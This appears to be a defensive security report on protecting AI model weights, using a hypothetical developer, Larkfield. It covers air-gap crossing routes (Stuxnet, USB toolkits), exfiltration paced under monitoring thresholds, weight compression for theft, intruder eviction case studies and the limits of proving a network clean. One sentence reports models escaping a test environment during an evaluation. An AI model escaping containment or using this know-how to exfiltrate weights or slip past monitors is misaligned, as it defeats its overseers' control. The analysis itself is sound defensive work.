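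Paying maintainers wouldn't have prevented the Axios compromise, where the attackers deceived a maintainer who was doing his job. Paid positions could also attract impostors. A state that already places its IT workers in remote jobs under false names could have one of them apply, and Tan, with two years of good contributions, would have been a strong candidate.

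## Whether a foothold in office systems can reach an isolated training enclave

Suppose Larkfield builds a training enclave in its third year, with its own machines in its own building, while the intruder still controls laptops and accounts in the office network. To steal the next model, the intruder has to get into the enclave and get a very large file out. An air gap removes the network connection between the office and the enclave, but people, software and equipment still have to cross, and an office foothold gives the intruder some influence over all of them.

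### The clean source principle

Microsoft's guidance on protecting administrator access, *Success criteria for privileged access strategy*, includes the clean source principle, which says that whatever controls a system must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. Petri, an IT news site, applies this principle to the server that manages accounts in a Windows network. Anyone who controls its administrators' accounts or workstations controls the server, so those accounts and workstations need the same protection as the server.

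Control also passes along chains. If an IT employee's laptop can change a build server, and the enclave runs what that server produces, an intruder on the laptop can control the enclave. Microsoft notes that most companies have many thousands of these relationships, accumulated over decades, and that attackers often use automated tools to find a path through them. According to SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025), companies constantly break the rule, though SpecterOps has an interest in the problem because its software maps such paths.

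The rule applies to past as well as present access. If the intruder altered a script in Larkfield's second year and the enclave runs it in the third, the intruder has some control over the enclave even if Larkfield has since removed every foothold.

### Accounts, laptops and build tools

Shared sign-in is the shortest route into the enclave. It is available if anything there accepts tokens from the office's identity provider, or if the enclave's own identity provider copies accounts and permissions from the office. An intruder who could forge tokens, as Storm-0558 did, could then sign in as one of the enclave's engineers. A true air gap would prevent this because the intruder would have no connection through which to present the token, but a firewall alone may not stop an intruder who has a valid token.

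The second route is through an administrator's laptop, and it stays open as long as any device used for email or web browsing can also manage the enclave. An intruder who controls the laptop can wait until the administrator has signed in and entered his second factor, then act through his session. Some companies sell a checkpoint between the laptop and the sensitive system, and argue that it makes an ordinary laptop safe enough. Microsoft disagrees, based on the incidents it has investigated. It accepts personal devices for everyday work, where less is at stake, but not for administering sensitive systems.

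A second laptop used only for the enclave closes this route if office systems can't control it. Many companies manage all their laptops with one tool that can install software on any of them. If Larkfield enrolls the new laptop in that tool, an intruder who controls the tool controls the laptop too.

An intruder in the office network could use build and deployment tools to get malicious code into the enclave if the enclave runs software built on that network. Requiring all code to be signed, as the draft SL5 standard does, doesn't help if the signing also happens in the office, because the intruder can tamper with the software before it is signed. Larkfield could close this route by rebuilding everything from source code inside the enclave, with tools and keys that stay there. Malicious changes to the source code would still get through unless a reviewer noticed them.

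### Packages, data and equipment

Larkfield can't close the import route completely. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024, Nevo explained that even an air-gapped AI system needs security updates and training data, which people usually carry across on USB sticks. But Larkfield can control whether an office intruder gets a chance to alter them. If staff check packages on an office server and copy them to a drive the next day, the intruder can swap a file overnight. Enclave staff can catch the swap by comparing each package's fingerprint with a record they obtained independently. An attacker would then have to corrupt the package at its origin, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils, which doesn't require a foothold at Larkfield.

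The import service can also have flaws. In July 2026, a package service at the edge of an OpenAI test environment was a weak point when the company's own models got out during a security evaluation, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*.

Training data is harder to check than packages. Larkfield collected much of it on the office network over several years, so nobody else has a clean copy to compare it with, and any poisoned files would enter the enclave with the rest.

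An intruder who can learn from Larkfield's orders which machines are going to the enclave could reach it by tampering with them. Saboteurs supplied Iran's nuclear program with manipulated mechanical and electrical parts before anyone attacked it with software, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013).

Larkfield could make such tampering less reliable by buying servers for the whole company and choosing the enclave's machines at random. Suppose a state tampers with 2 servers out of 1,000 and the enclave takes 200. The enclave then has about a 36 percent chance of getting at least one of them. If the intruder had read an order marked for the enclave, that chance could be nearly 100 percent. Microsoft treats a detailed review of every component as optional and less urgent than its other advice, but considers it appropriate for organizations that face highly sophisticated attackers,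 a group that includes any developer expecting SL5 attackers.

### What Stuxnet took

The best-documented case of malware crossing an air gap is Stuxnet, which attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and was discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the attackers needed a person or device to carry the malware inside.

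The attackers behind Stuxnet started with the Natanz plant's suppliers. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) traced the 2009 and 2010 versions to five Iranian organizations, most of them specialists in industrial automation. The fifth was probably the main maker of Iran's centrifuges. Stuxnet kept a log of each computer it infected, which let investigators reconstruct its path. The attackers infected one company within hours of finishing a new version of the malware, too fast for someone to have delivered it on a USB stick. They infected the same computer again the next year, and infected another of the companies three times. All the infections began outside Natanz, according to a Symantec researcher cited in Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014).

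Langner, an expert on industrial control systems, concluded that the malware then entered the plant on contractors' laptops and USB sticks. The contractors had permission to connect these devices to the most sensitive equipment, so firewalls and air gaps made no difference. He thought insiders who help an attacker unknowingly matter much more than the few who do it deliberately.

Someone may also have deliberately helped the attackers. Langner noticed that only the later version of Stuxnet could spread by itself, and inferred that the attackers had lost contact with whoever had carried the earlier one. In 2024, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence in 2005 had brought Stuxnet into Natanz on a water pump. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump* includes Langner's reply that a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet. The engineer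 may still have brought it in some other way.

The newspaper also reported that Stuxnet cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop, attributing the figure to Michael Hayden, the CIA's director at the time. Two prominent security researchers doubted the figure. If it is right, Stuxnet cost at least as much as the largest operation on RAND's scale. But much of that money had little to do with crossing the air gap. Langner thought that the attackers must have tested the malware on a working copy of the plant's centrifuges, and estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. Someone stealing weights would also need to hide, but would not have to make damaged machinery look as if it had failed by chance.

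It is unclear how well Stuxnet worked. In a preliminary assessment, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain. Langner estimated that the attack set the Iranian program back by two years. But he also pointed out that outsiders do not know how many controllers the malware infected, and that the breakages could in theory have had another cause.

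For Larkfield, the office network would be the way in, as the Iranian suppliers were for Stuxnet. An intruder who has been there for two years knows which engineers work in the enclave, and may control the laptops on which they prepare their drives. One important difference is that malware that steals weights has to get them out of the enclave, whereas Stuxnet could do its damage without sending anything back. It kept running on its own after Iran blocked its communications in August 2010.

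### Seventeen toolkits and no success rate

Other attackers have brought information out of isolated networks. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known set of malware built to cross air gaps and counted 17 over 15 years. All were for spying and used USB drives. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on a Windows feature that runs programs automatically from a drive. Researchers have shown that data can also leak across an air gap through physical signals from a computer, but ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker doing this.

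Most of the toolkits began with an internet-connected computer. Once someone plugged a USB drive into it, the malware copied itself to the drive, then ran when the person used the drive on the isolated side. When the drive returned, the malware sent out what it had collected. An intruder with an office foothold already controls such a computer. In the rarer cases, the attackers apparently had a person on site. About half of the toolkits could only bring information out, so the attackers couldn't send in new instructions.

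ESET counted toolkits, not attempts, so its review can't show how often such attacks succeed. Suppose attackers used the 17 toolkits to get into 17 isolated networks. That would be alarming if they had tried 20 networks, but air gaps would look very effective if they had tried 500. The public record is equally compatible with both.

It also leaves out an unknown number of successful attacks. Security companies usually find new malware through reports that their products send back, and computers on isolated networks don't send any. Several toolkits were in use for many years before anyone exposed them. One dates from 2005 but wasn't publicly described until 2014, according to SecurityWeek. ESET knew of three others only from leaked documents and had never seen a copy. Someone uploaded the earliest known version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning site in 2007, and no one recognized it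 for six years.

Attackers have continued to use USB drives to reach isolated systems. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air-gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group that built two toolkits for such systems in five years. ESET found the group's tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021, and saw the group repeatedly target a European government organization from May 2022 to March 2024. A North Korean group has also used USB drives this way, according to VPNCentral's *North Korean APT37 Ruby Jumper Campaign Targets Air-Gapped Systems*, which credits the finding to the security company Zscaler.

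These cases are strong evidence that an air gap doesn't keep out a capable state if staff carry ordinary USB drives across it, but weaker evidence about a well-run AI enclave. All 17 toolkits attacked Windows, whereas training clusters usually run Linux, although the administrators' computers may not. Larkfield could also let staff read drives only at one guarded station, which copies approved files and never runs anything. That would leave an attacker with a much narrower opening than most of the toolkits used.

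Nevo considered air gaps well worth having, because malware that can cross one is hard to write and its operators get only occasional contact with it. But banning USB sticks isn't enough. He said anyone can buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that lets an attacker control a computer wirelessly, though he had seen no report of anyone using one in a real attack.

An attacker can reach the enclave through the staff who enter it, as long as they can carry devices in or copies out. Nevo calculated the risk of deliberate theft when 50 employees can read the weights and the developer is 98 percent confident that any given one would not steal them. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one would is still about 64 percent (1 − 0.98^50). An office foothold would help a state find that person. The developer can reduce the risk by letting very few people copy the weights, even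 if many work in the enclave.

### Getting a model out

Suppose the new model is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the enclave's connection to less protected systems is capped at 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second, as in the earlier example. The transfer would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A thief could shorten this by compressing the model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model about 16-fold. Their method replaces groups of weights with the nearest match from a short list, which damages the model, and then repairs the damage with further training. The repair used about 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the model's original training text. Afterward, the model's accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6 percent lower. Companies that compress models to run them cheaply rarely go beyond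 fourfold because they need the compressed version to work immediately, while a thief can do the repair later on its own computers.

At 16-fold compression, Larkfield's model would be 125 gigabytes, and the transfer would take about 12 days. This estimate may overstate the danger, because the 16-fold result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than a leading one, and is measured against uncompressed weights. If Larkfield's 2 terabytes were already compressed fourfold, the thief might gain only another factor of four, and the transfer would take about 46 days. But Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress. They suggested that 160-fold compression might be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters, though they had measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the repaired model worked.

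Their simple detection model assumes the defender has a fixed chance of noticing the theft each day. At 1 percent per day, the thief would have about a 16 percent chance of finishing the 185-day transfer unnoticed and about an 89 percent chance of finishing the 12-day one. The table shows what happens if the thief uses only part of the connection to attract less attention.

| Speed the thief uses | Full model | Compressed 16-fold | Chance of finishing the compressed copy unnoticed, at 1% per day |
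|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days | 89% |
| One-tenth of that | 5 years | 116 days | 31% |
| One-hundredth of that | 51 years | 3 years | Almost zero |

Going slowly is a mistake if the chance of detection is the same every day, but many monitoring systems raise an alarm only when traffic looks unusual. An intruder who stays below the alarm's threshold faces little extra risk from taking longer, and one who has been present for a long time is well placed to know the threshold. The intruder may also have been sending small amounts of data since before Larkfield installed the monitoring, in which case the system would have learned to treat that traffic as normal.

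A long stay also weakens a limit on transfer speed, because the total amount an intruder can copy out grows with time. At 1 megabit per second, an intruder can send out about 3.9 terabytes in a year. The intruder can't start copying a model before it exists, but can prepare the route, test it with harmless files and begin on the day training ends. The copying can then continue for as long as the model is worth stealing.

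Larkfield could instead limit the total amount of data that may ever leave, and require a person to approve any increase. An allowance of 50 gigabytes would stop a 125-gigabyte copy, however slowly the thief copied it. If 160-fold compression worked on Larkfield's model, the copy would be only 12.5 gigabytes, and the allowance would have to be smaller than that. Brown and colleagues also recommend putting a hidden mark in the weights, which would help the developer prove that a stolen copy was its own but would not prevent the theft.

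None of these limits stops someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. A 125-gigabyte file fits on an ordinary USB stick, so a developer that caps its network but lets staff take drives home has blocked only one way out. The developer also has to move the weights out of the enclave to run the model for customers on other servers. Brown and colleagues assumed that their thief was on one of those servers, hiding pieces of the model in its answers to fake customers. An intruder who can't reach the enclave could wait until the model is released. The enclave would still have protected any model that Larkfield decided was too dangerous to release.

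### Which separations break the link

An old foothold is useful to the intruder as long as it gives them control of something that also controls part of the enclave. Some ways of separating the enclave break that chain of control, and others add steps for the intruder.

| Separation | Effect on an office foothold |
|---|---|
| Identity provider that accepts nothing from the office | Breaks the link through sign-in |
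| Laptops that the office neither connects to nor manages | Breaks the link through administrators' devices |
| Building all software again inside the enclave | Breaks the link through build tools, but not through source code written in the office |
| Fingerprints obtained independently of the office | Breaks the link through packages; attacks on the packages' makers remain |
| Firewalls, checkpoints and approval of each session | Lengthens the link |
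| Scanning drives and data before import | Lengthens the link, since a new kind of tampering may pass |
| Buying equipment in bulk and choosing at random | Lengthens the link |
| Cap on outgoing speed | Lengthens the theft |
| Small total allowance for outgoing data | Blocks theft over the network, but not on a drive |

If Larkfield's enclave shares a sign-in system or administrators' laptops with the office, an intruder could very likely carry a foothold from the office into the enclave using only methods that state hackers already use routinely. An enclave that adopts every measure in the table is a much harder target. The intruder would still know its staff, suppliers and schedule, but would have to mount a new operation to get in, perhaps on the scale of Stuxnet.

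The code Larkfield wrote and the training data it collected on its old network would remain the weakest point. Larkfield can replace a laptop or an identity provider, but it can't train its next model without bringing years of work into the enclave. Anything the intruder had altered would come in with it. Stealing the weights this way would still be hard, because the altered code would have to send them out of an isolated enclave.

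## Why entrenched intruders are hard to remove

Most routes from Larkfield's office network into its enclave would matter much less if Larkfield could remove the intruder first. But the intruder can notice an eviction attempt and respond, and closing most routes achieves little if the intruder uses one that remains to open more.

### Five steps, in order

| Step | What Larkfield does | What goes wrong without it |
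|---|---|---|
| Watch quietly | Observes the intruder without touching anything it uses | The intruder realizes that Larkfield has found it and changes its methods |
| Map every route | Lists each account, device, key, application and supplier the intruder could use | A forgotten route lets the intruder back in |
| Cut all routes at once | Takes the network offline and closes everything on the list | The intruder uses the remaining routes to make new ones |
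| Reset trust | Replaces passwords and signing keys, and rebuilds machines | The intruder signs in with credentials it copied earlier |
| Look for return | Monitors closely for weeks or months | The intruder comes back and nobody notices |

Removing only part of an intruder's access can leave the victim worse off than leaving the intruder alone. Suppose Larkfield discovers the extra device on the recruiter's account and removes it the same afternoon. The intruder's next check fails, which might mean only that the recruiter has a new phone. When Larkfield changes the administrator's password the next day, the intruder knows it has been discovered. It uses a contractor's account it still controls to set up footholds of a kind Larkfield has never seen, and Larkfield's investigators have to start again.

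Intruders have tried to keep or regain access after being discovered. The BRICKSTORM group planted a backdoor set to activate later while its victim was investigating, and the intruders at HPE returned after planned removals. In 2014, Russian hackers in the US State Department's unclassified email system opened new connections as defenders closed the old ones.

Watching an intruder for longer makes complete removal more likely. If the intruder has six routes and investigators have an 80 percent chance of finding each, they have about a 26 percent chance of finding all six (0.8^6). If further watching raises the chance for each route to 95 percent, the chance of finding all six rises to about 74 percent. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, like the earlier calculation for independent footholds.

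But the intruder can keep stealing while investigators watch. Littleton accepted that risk when federal officials asked to study its intruders. If an intruder got in recently and has only one way in, the victim may do better to cut it off immediately.

Even after a complete eviction, the intruder still knows which servers run old software, which administrators approve requests without checking, and what the monitoring misses. If it took six months to get from a first laptop to the build system, it might need only a few weeks the second time. Storm-0558 could turn to phishing as soon as it lost its stolen key because it already knew which mailboxes it wanted. Larkfield can reduce this advantage by changing its network during the eviction, so that what the intruder knows about it is out of date when it returns.

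### CISA's instructions after SolarWinds

The most detailed public plan for an eviction is CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021). It told US federal agencies how to remove the Russian group if they had run the tampered Orion software and found signs that the hackers had gone further. It has three phases, and CISA said agencies had to complete every step in order.

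In the first phase, pre-eviction, an agency works out how far the intrusion could extend. CISA counted machines as part of the same network if they trusted each other or shared any account credentials with an affected copy of Orion. An agency that couldn't confirm all its account activity was harmless had to assume the hackers held the most powerful credentials on its Orion server. It also had to plan the removal over channels the hackers couldn't read, which ruled out its own email if that was compromised.

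The second phase, eviction, begins with disconnecting the network from the internet. Staff then reset the master account that Windows networks use to authenticate users. They do this twice because the system still accepts the previous key after a single reset. They remove known malware, delete any second-factor devices they can't account for, and rebuild machines the hackers altered. They replace all passwords and keys only after regaining control of the administrators' accounts, because hackers who still controlled the sign-in system could steal the new ones. Finally, they cut the links between the office network and the cloud, clean up the cloud accounts, and restart every server and workstation.

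In the third phase, post-eviction, senior leaders hear what risk remains and decide whether to reconnect. The agency spends the next 60 days tightening security on its administrators' accounts. It also has to watch for the hackers' return because the group, according to CISA, "has demonstrated extreme patience".

CISA expected the network to be offline for three to five days. An agency could keep some systems connected only if it could reliably identify every compromised machine, account and connection. CISA warned that this would be difficult where hackers had stolen many credentials, because the hackers' activity would often look like normal work.

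It also warned that agencies that did an incomplete job would face a substantial risk of long-term, undetected access. Where the hackers had administrators' credentials or had forged tokens, fixing individual machines and accounts would probably not remove them, and a full rebuild was often the safest choice. CISA's shorter notice for senior leaders, *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), said that the hackers had created backdoors so that they could return, and that fully evicting them would be costly and highly challenging.

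CISA's eviction plan reflects its experience responding to these intrusions, but it doesn't measure how often evictions succeed. It also shows how long an urgent eviction can take. CISA published the guidance in mid-May 2021 and gave agencies until July 16, about nine weeks later, or 90 days from the discovery of any new activity by the hackers.

### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The intruders took records of many customers' calls and texts, and the contents of calls and texts for a much smaller number of people, many of whom worked in government or politics. They also targeted Donald Trump's phone during the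 2024 presidential campaign.

The FBI began investigating Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telecom networks in the late spring of 2024. On December 3, US officials told reporters that they still didn't know the campaign's full scope. According to CyberScoop's *U.S. government says Salt Typhoon is still in telecom networks*, Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, said of fully evicting the intruders, "I think it would be impossible for us to predict a time frame."

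News reports of that day's briefing differed. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that officials suggested they had cleared some of the networks, while Cybersecurity Dive reported that nobody had yet removed the group from any of them. The next day, Anne Neuberger, the White House official who had also led the response to SolarWinds, said she didn't believe any company had fully removed the intruders, according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024).

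Officials gave several reasons for the difficulty.

- The hackers had got in differently at each company and gone to different depths, so no single fix would work everywhere.
- They had erased logs, and many companies hadn't kept adequate logs in the first place, Neuberger said.
- Some equipment might need replacing, which Greene said the government still had to discuss with the companies.

Axios' *Codebook* (2024) added that old equipment and years of mergers were probably making the hackers harder to remove, since a merged company may not know everything it owns. Officials had seen the hackers exploit only existing weaknesses, so ordinary techniques are enough to make an intruder very hard to remove from a large, old network.

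Greene also expected the hackers to return after removal, saying he had no "illusion that once we kick off these actors they're not going to come back" (Klepper, 2024, *FBI tells telecom firms to boost network security*).

A ninth company discovered that it had been a victim only after officials described the hackers' techniques and how to spot them, according to The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*. Other companies then said they had eradicated the group from their networks. Only days earlier, Neuberger had said she would feel more confident that the hackers were gone once companies had made their networks defensible, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Companies have a commercial reason to announce that they are clean, but they also know their own networks better than officials do.

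In 2025, Brett Leatherman, the FBI's top cyber official, described the hackers as "largely contained" and "dormant" in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*. He said they were locked into the places they had reached and weren't actively stealing information. Containing the hackers without removing them may have ended the immediate harm to phone customers, but it would do little to reassure Larkfield, whose intruder was dormant for most of two years.

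In December 2025, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that intelligence agencies were giving him conflicting assessments of the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon. "I believe they're still inside," he told reporters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). Two months later, Michael Machtinger of the FBI told a conference that threats from the group were "still very much ongoing" (CyberScoop, 2026). According to SC Media, he also said that the FBI and CISA had successfully mitigated the intrusions but that the group kept trying to get in through old, vulnerable systems.

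By the end of 2026, no US official appeared to have publicly declared all nine networks clean. Machtinger's remarks are consistent with a successful eviction followed by new attempts, or with some hackers still being inside. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and Warner's comments suggest that government agencies disagreed about it in late 2025.

Some of the conditions that may have helped the hackers also outlasted the investigation. Congressional investigators found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States, even though American regulators had barred them from offering services. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*. Regulators had never ordered the carriers to remove equipment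 from other companies' data centers, Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks* reported. The carriers held this access openly, so it isn't a hacker's foothold in the usual sense. The investigators said only that such connections may have helped Salt Typhoon. But the case shows that barring a carrier's services can leave its other access in place.

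### Nortel

Nortel, once a giant Canadian telecommunications company, found an intrusion and didn't deal with it. Hackers who appeared to be working from China had got in by 2000, using seven passwords stolen from top executives, including the chief executive, according to the Benton Institute's *Chinese Hackers Suspected In Long-Term Nortel Breach*. They took technical papers, research reports, business plans and employees' emails.

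Nortel discovered the breach in 2004, but the hacking continued for years. In 2009, Brian Shields, who led the company's internal investigation, found that spyware hidden on laptops was sending emails and other sensitive information to servers near Beijing, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012). Shields said the hackers "had plenty of time" in *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012).

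By then, Nortel was bankrupt and selling off its businesses. IEEE Spectrum's *Nortel Penetrated by Hackers Since at Least 2000* raised the possibility that the buyers were getting the spyware too. Microsoft may have acquired spyware this way when it bought Affirmed Networks.

These accounts all come from one Wall Street Journal article that relied heavily on Shields, a former employee who may have had his own view of who was to blame. It is also unclear whether the hackers kept their access throughout or lost it and returned. Either way, the five years between the discovery and the laptop findings are more worrying than the four years before the discovery, because by then Nortel knew it had a problem.

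### Two removals that seem to have held

Singapore's government ran one of the largest publicly known operations to remove hackers from networks. The country's four main telephone companies found an advanced hacking group, UNC3886, in their networks and told the authorities, who began a joint operation in March 2025. The hackers had used a zero-day to get past one company's firewall. They had also hidden themselves with rootkits, malicious software that conceals other malware and gives its operator full control of a computer, so defenders had to check the networks comprehensively, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026).

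More than 100 defenders from six agencies worked with the companies for more than 11 months. They closed the hacking group's access points, expanded monitoring, and found no evidence that the group had taken customer records or disrupted services. To protect the operation, the government kept the group's name secret until July 2025 and withheld further details until February 2026.

The hackers stole a small amount of technical data. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, thought it would probably help them "understand the terrain". In Teo (2026), *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, she said that the operation had limited the attackers' activities "for now". The agency later said it had contained the incident. That is encouraging, but the judgment comes from the people who ran the operation, and too little time has passed to know whether it will hold against a patient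 group.

T-Mobile removed its intruder much faster. In late 2024, its engineers noticed someone running commands on its routers that seemed to probe the structure of the network, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The intruder had come through another provider's network, so T-Mobile cut that connection, SecurityWeek reported. The company said it no longer saw the intruder in its systems and that no sensitive customer data had been exposed. Jeff Simon, its security chief, and three colleagues also drove to a data center near Seattle and cut the cable to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*.

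T-Mobile acted without first watching its intruder quietly for long, but it had spent months searching for suspicious activity and apparently caught the intruder early. The intruder had little time to build other ways back in, so the case is better evidence for good monitoring than for eviction. Most of what is known about it also comes from the company itself. Singapore's case is a better test of removing a well-hidden intruder, and that removal took a national effort.

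### Stopping a training run

AI developers would have some advantages over telephone companies. Their networks are newer and smaller, and a few days offline would inconvenience customers but wouldn't cut off emergency calls. Larkfield could probably disconnect its office network for five days without lasting harm.

The training cluster is harder to clear of intruders. Under CISA's definition, it belongs to the same network as the office if the two share account credentials or trust each other's sign-ins. Larkfield would then have to include it in the eviction, restarting every server and replacing every key, which would stop any training run in progress.

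Suppose Larkfield is halfway through a 100-day training run that costs $200 million, or $2 million a day. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so Larkfield could resume from the latest copy and would lose mostly time. Five idle days would cost $10 million. If its staff needed another two weeks to rebuild machines and check the training code, the 19 idle days would cost $38 million. Larkfield would also have to decide whether to trust the saved copy, which the intruder may have been able to alter.

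Letting the run finish first, as managers would be tempted to do, would give the intruder 50 more days to prepare and then the chance to copy the model when it is most valuable, at the end of training. If waiting carried a 20 percent chance of theft and Larkfield valued the loss at what the run cost, the expected loss would be $40 million, about the same as the cost of stopping. A developer that counted only its own losses could reasonably choose to stop or wait, but it would be ignoring the main reason to protect a dangerous model, which is the harm other people might suffer if a hostile state had it.

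If Larkfield halts the run before its investigators have mapped the intruder's routes, the sudden stop may alert the intruder. Larkfield could instead pause the run under a believable pretext, such as a hardware fault, and move the saved copy to storage with no connection to the office. Staff would have to arrange this in person or on new phones and laptops, because the intruder can read the company's chat and email.

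Larkfield also couldn't do all of the removal itself. A developer that rents its cluster can't reset the cloud company's administrator accounts. It also can't cut its connection to that company, as T-Mobile did with a neighboring network, without losing the machines its model trains on. Singapore's operation involved more than 100 defenders, and Larkfield has only a few hundred employees in total. It would need outside investigators, which CISA advised agencies to consider, and should have them under contract before it finds an intruder.

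Separate credentials for the training cluster would make the choice easier. If the cluster accepted nothing from the office, Larkfield might be able to keep training while it cleaned the rest of its network, as CISA's exception for uncompromised systems allows. But the separation would have to be in place before the intruder reached the cluster, and Larkfield would need good evidence that nobody had crossed it.

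## Whether an organization can show that it is free of intruders

Before Larkfield resumes training, its managers will want to hear that the intruder has gone. Its investigators could say that they searched and found no intruder, that an intruder is now unlikely, or that there is no intruder. A poor search could also find nothing. Calling an intruder unlikely is a judgment about the network that depends on how likely an intrusion was beforehand and how good the search was. To say that there is no intruder, the investigators would need proof covering every machine, account and key.

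Public statements often don't distinguish between finding no intruder and having none. T-Mobile said it no longer saw its intruder, which describes only what its search found. Other Salt Typhoon victims said they had eradicated the group, which is a much stronger claim.

Larkfield can't prove that no intruder has access, because some of the evidence isn't on its network. If an intruder copied a signing key, investigators could examine every file Larkfield owns without learning about the copy. Two results from 1984 show that proof is difficult even for software that investigators can examine directly.

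### Cohen's virus and Thompson's compiler

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can correctly identify every virus. If a perfect detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. The detector would be wrong in both cases. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list other problems that no program can solve in every case, including detecting code that waits for a trigger, as one copy of the BRICKSTORM backdoor did.

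This matters less in practice than it seems to. Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program, so a detector could still be right nearly all the time. A defender can also limit what programs are able to do. For example, a computer can run a suspicious program on temporary copies of its files, so that the program can't infect the real ones even if it is a virus. Larkfield could allow only approved programs to run on its most important servers. And many intruders don't need a virus, because they sign in with an administrator's password.

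Cohen also observed that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and for any particular detector there is a virus that can evade it. The second point is a more practical problem for Larkfield, whose intruder has had two years to study its alarms.

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, argued that reading a program's source code may not reveal what the program does. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the form that computers run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes changing a compiler in two ways. When the compiler processed the Unix sign-in program, it added a secret password that would open any account, and when it compiled a new version of itself, it added both changes. Thompson could then delete the changes from the compiler's source code, and the compiler would still add them to each new version.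 Someone could read all the source code for both programs and find nothing wrong.

The attack requires tampering with a compiler that the victim uses, which is hard but possible. According to thaliaarchi's notes in *Trusting Trust*, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack inside his own organization. A colleague noticed because a bug made the compiler one byte larger each time it compiled itself. wiert.me's blog post *Ken Thompson* (2016) lists two later cases of malware that used compilers, involving the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015.

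Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a good test for Thompson's trick. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final file should match it exactly. To pass the test, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers, and the defender chooses the second one. Wheeler demonstrated the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that he had deliberately corrupted.

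Passing Wheeler's test shows only that the compiler matches its source code, which someone still has to read. The test is much harder to apply to hardware, because it is difficult to check whether a chip matches its design. Wheeler cites University of Michigan researchers who in 2016 demonstrated a way to sabotage a processor that a single employee at a chip factory could carry out.

### What a clean search is worth

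Larkfield can't prove that it has no intruders, so it has to estimate how likely one is. Suppose its head of security thinks there is a 30 percent chance of one. That figure is an assumption, because public evidence about AI developers can't settle it. Suppose also that her team's search would find 70 percent of intruders.

Of 1,000 companies in this position, 300 would have an intruder, and the search would find 210 of those and miss 90. The 700 companies without an intruder would also get a clean result. Of the 790 clean results, 90 would be wrong, so after a clean result Larkfield's chance of having an intruder is still about 11 percent.

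An equally good second search, by a team using entirely different methods, would find 63 of the 90 that remain. That leaves 27 wrong results out of 727, or about 4 percent. But if the second team uses the same tools, reads the same logs and skips the same devices, it misses the same 90 intruders, and the chance of a wrong result stays at 11 percent.

Real searches fall in between. Suppose 60 of the 300 intruders are in places that neither team examines, such as the chips that start a computer. The first search finds 210 of the other 240, and the second finds about 26 of the remaining 30. Larkfield's chance of having an intruder is then about 8 percent. More searches of the same kind would hardly reduce it, so it is better to pay for a different kind.

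| Chance of an intruder before searching | After one clean search that finds 70% | After two independent searches that each find 70% | After one clean search that finds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 7% |
| 30% | 11% | 4% | 23% |
| 60% | 31% | 12% | 51% |

The last column may be more accurate for a patient state group, because a team that finds 70 percent of all intruders could find a much smaller share of the careful ones.

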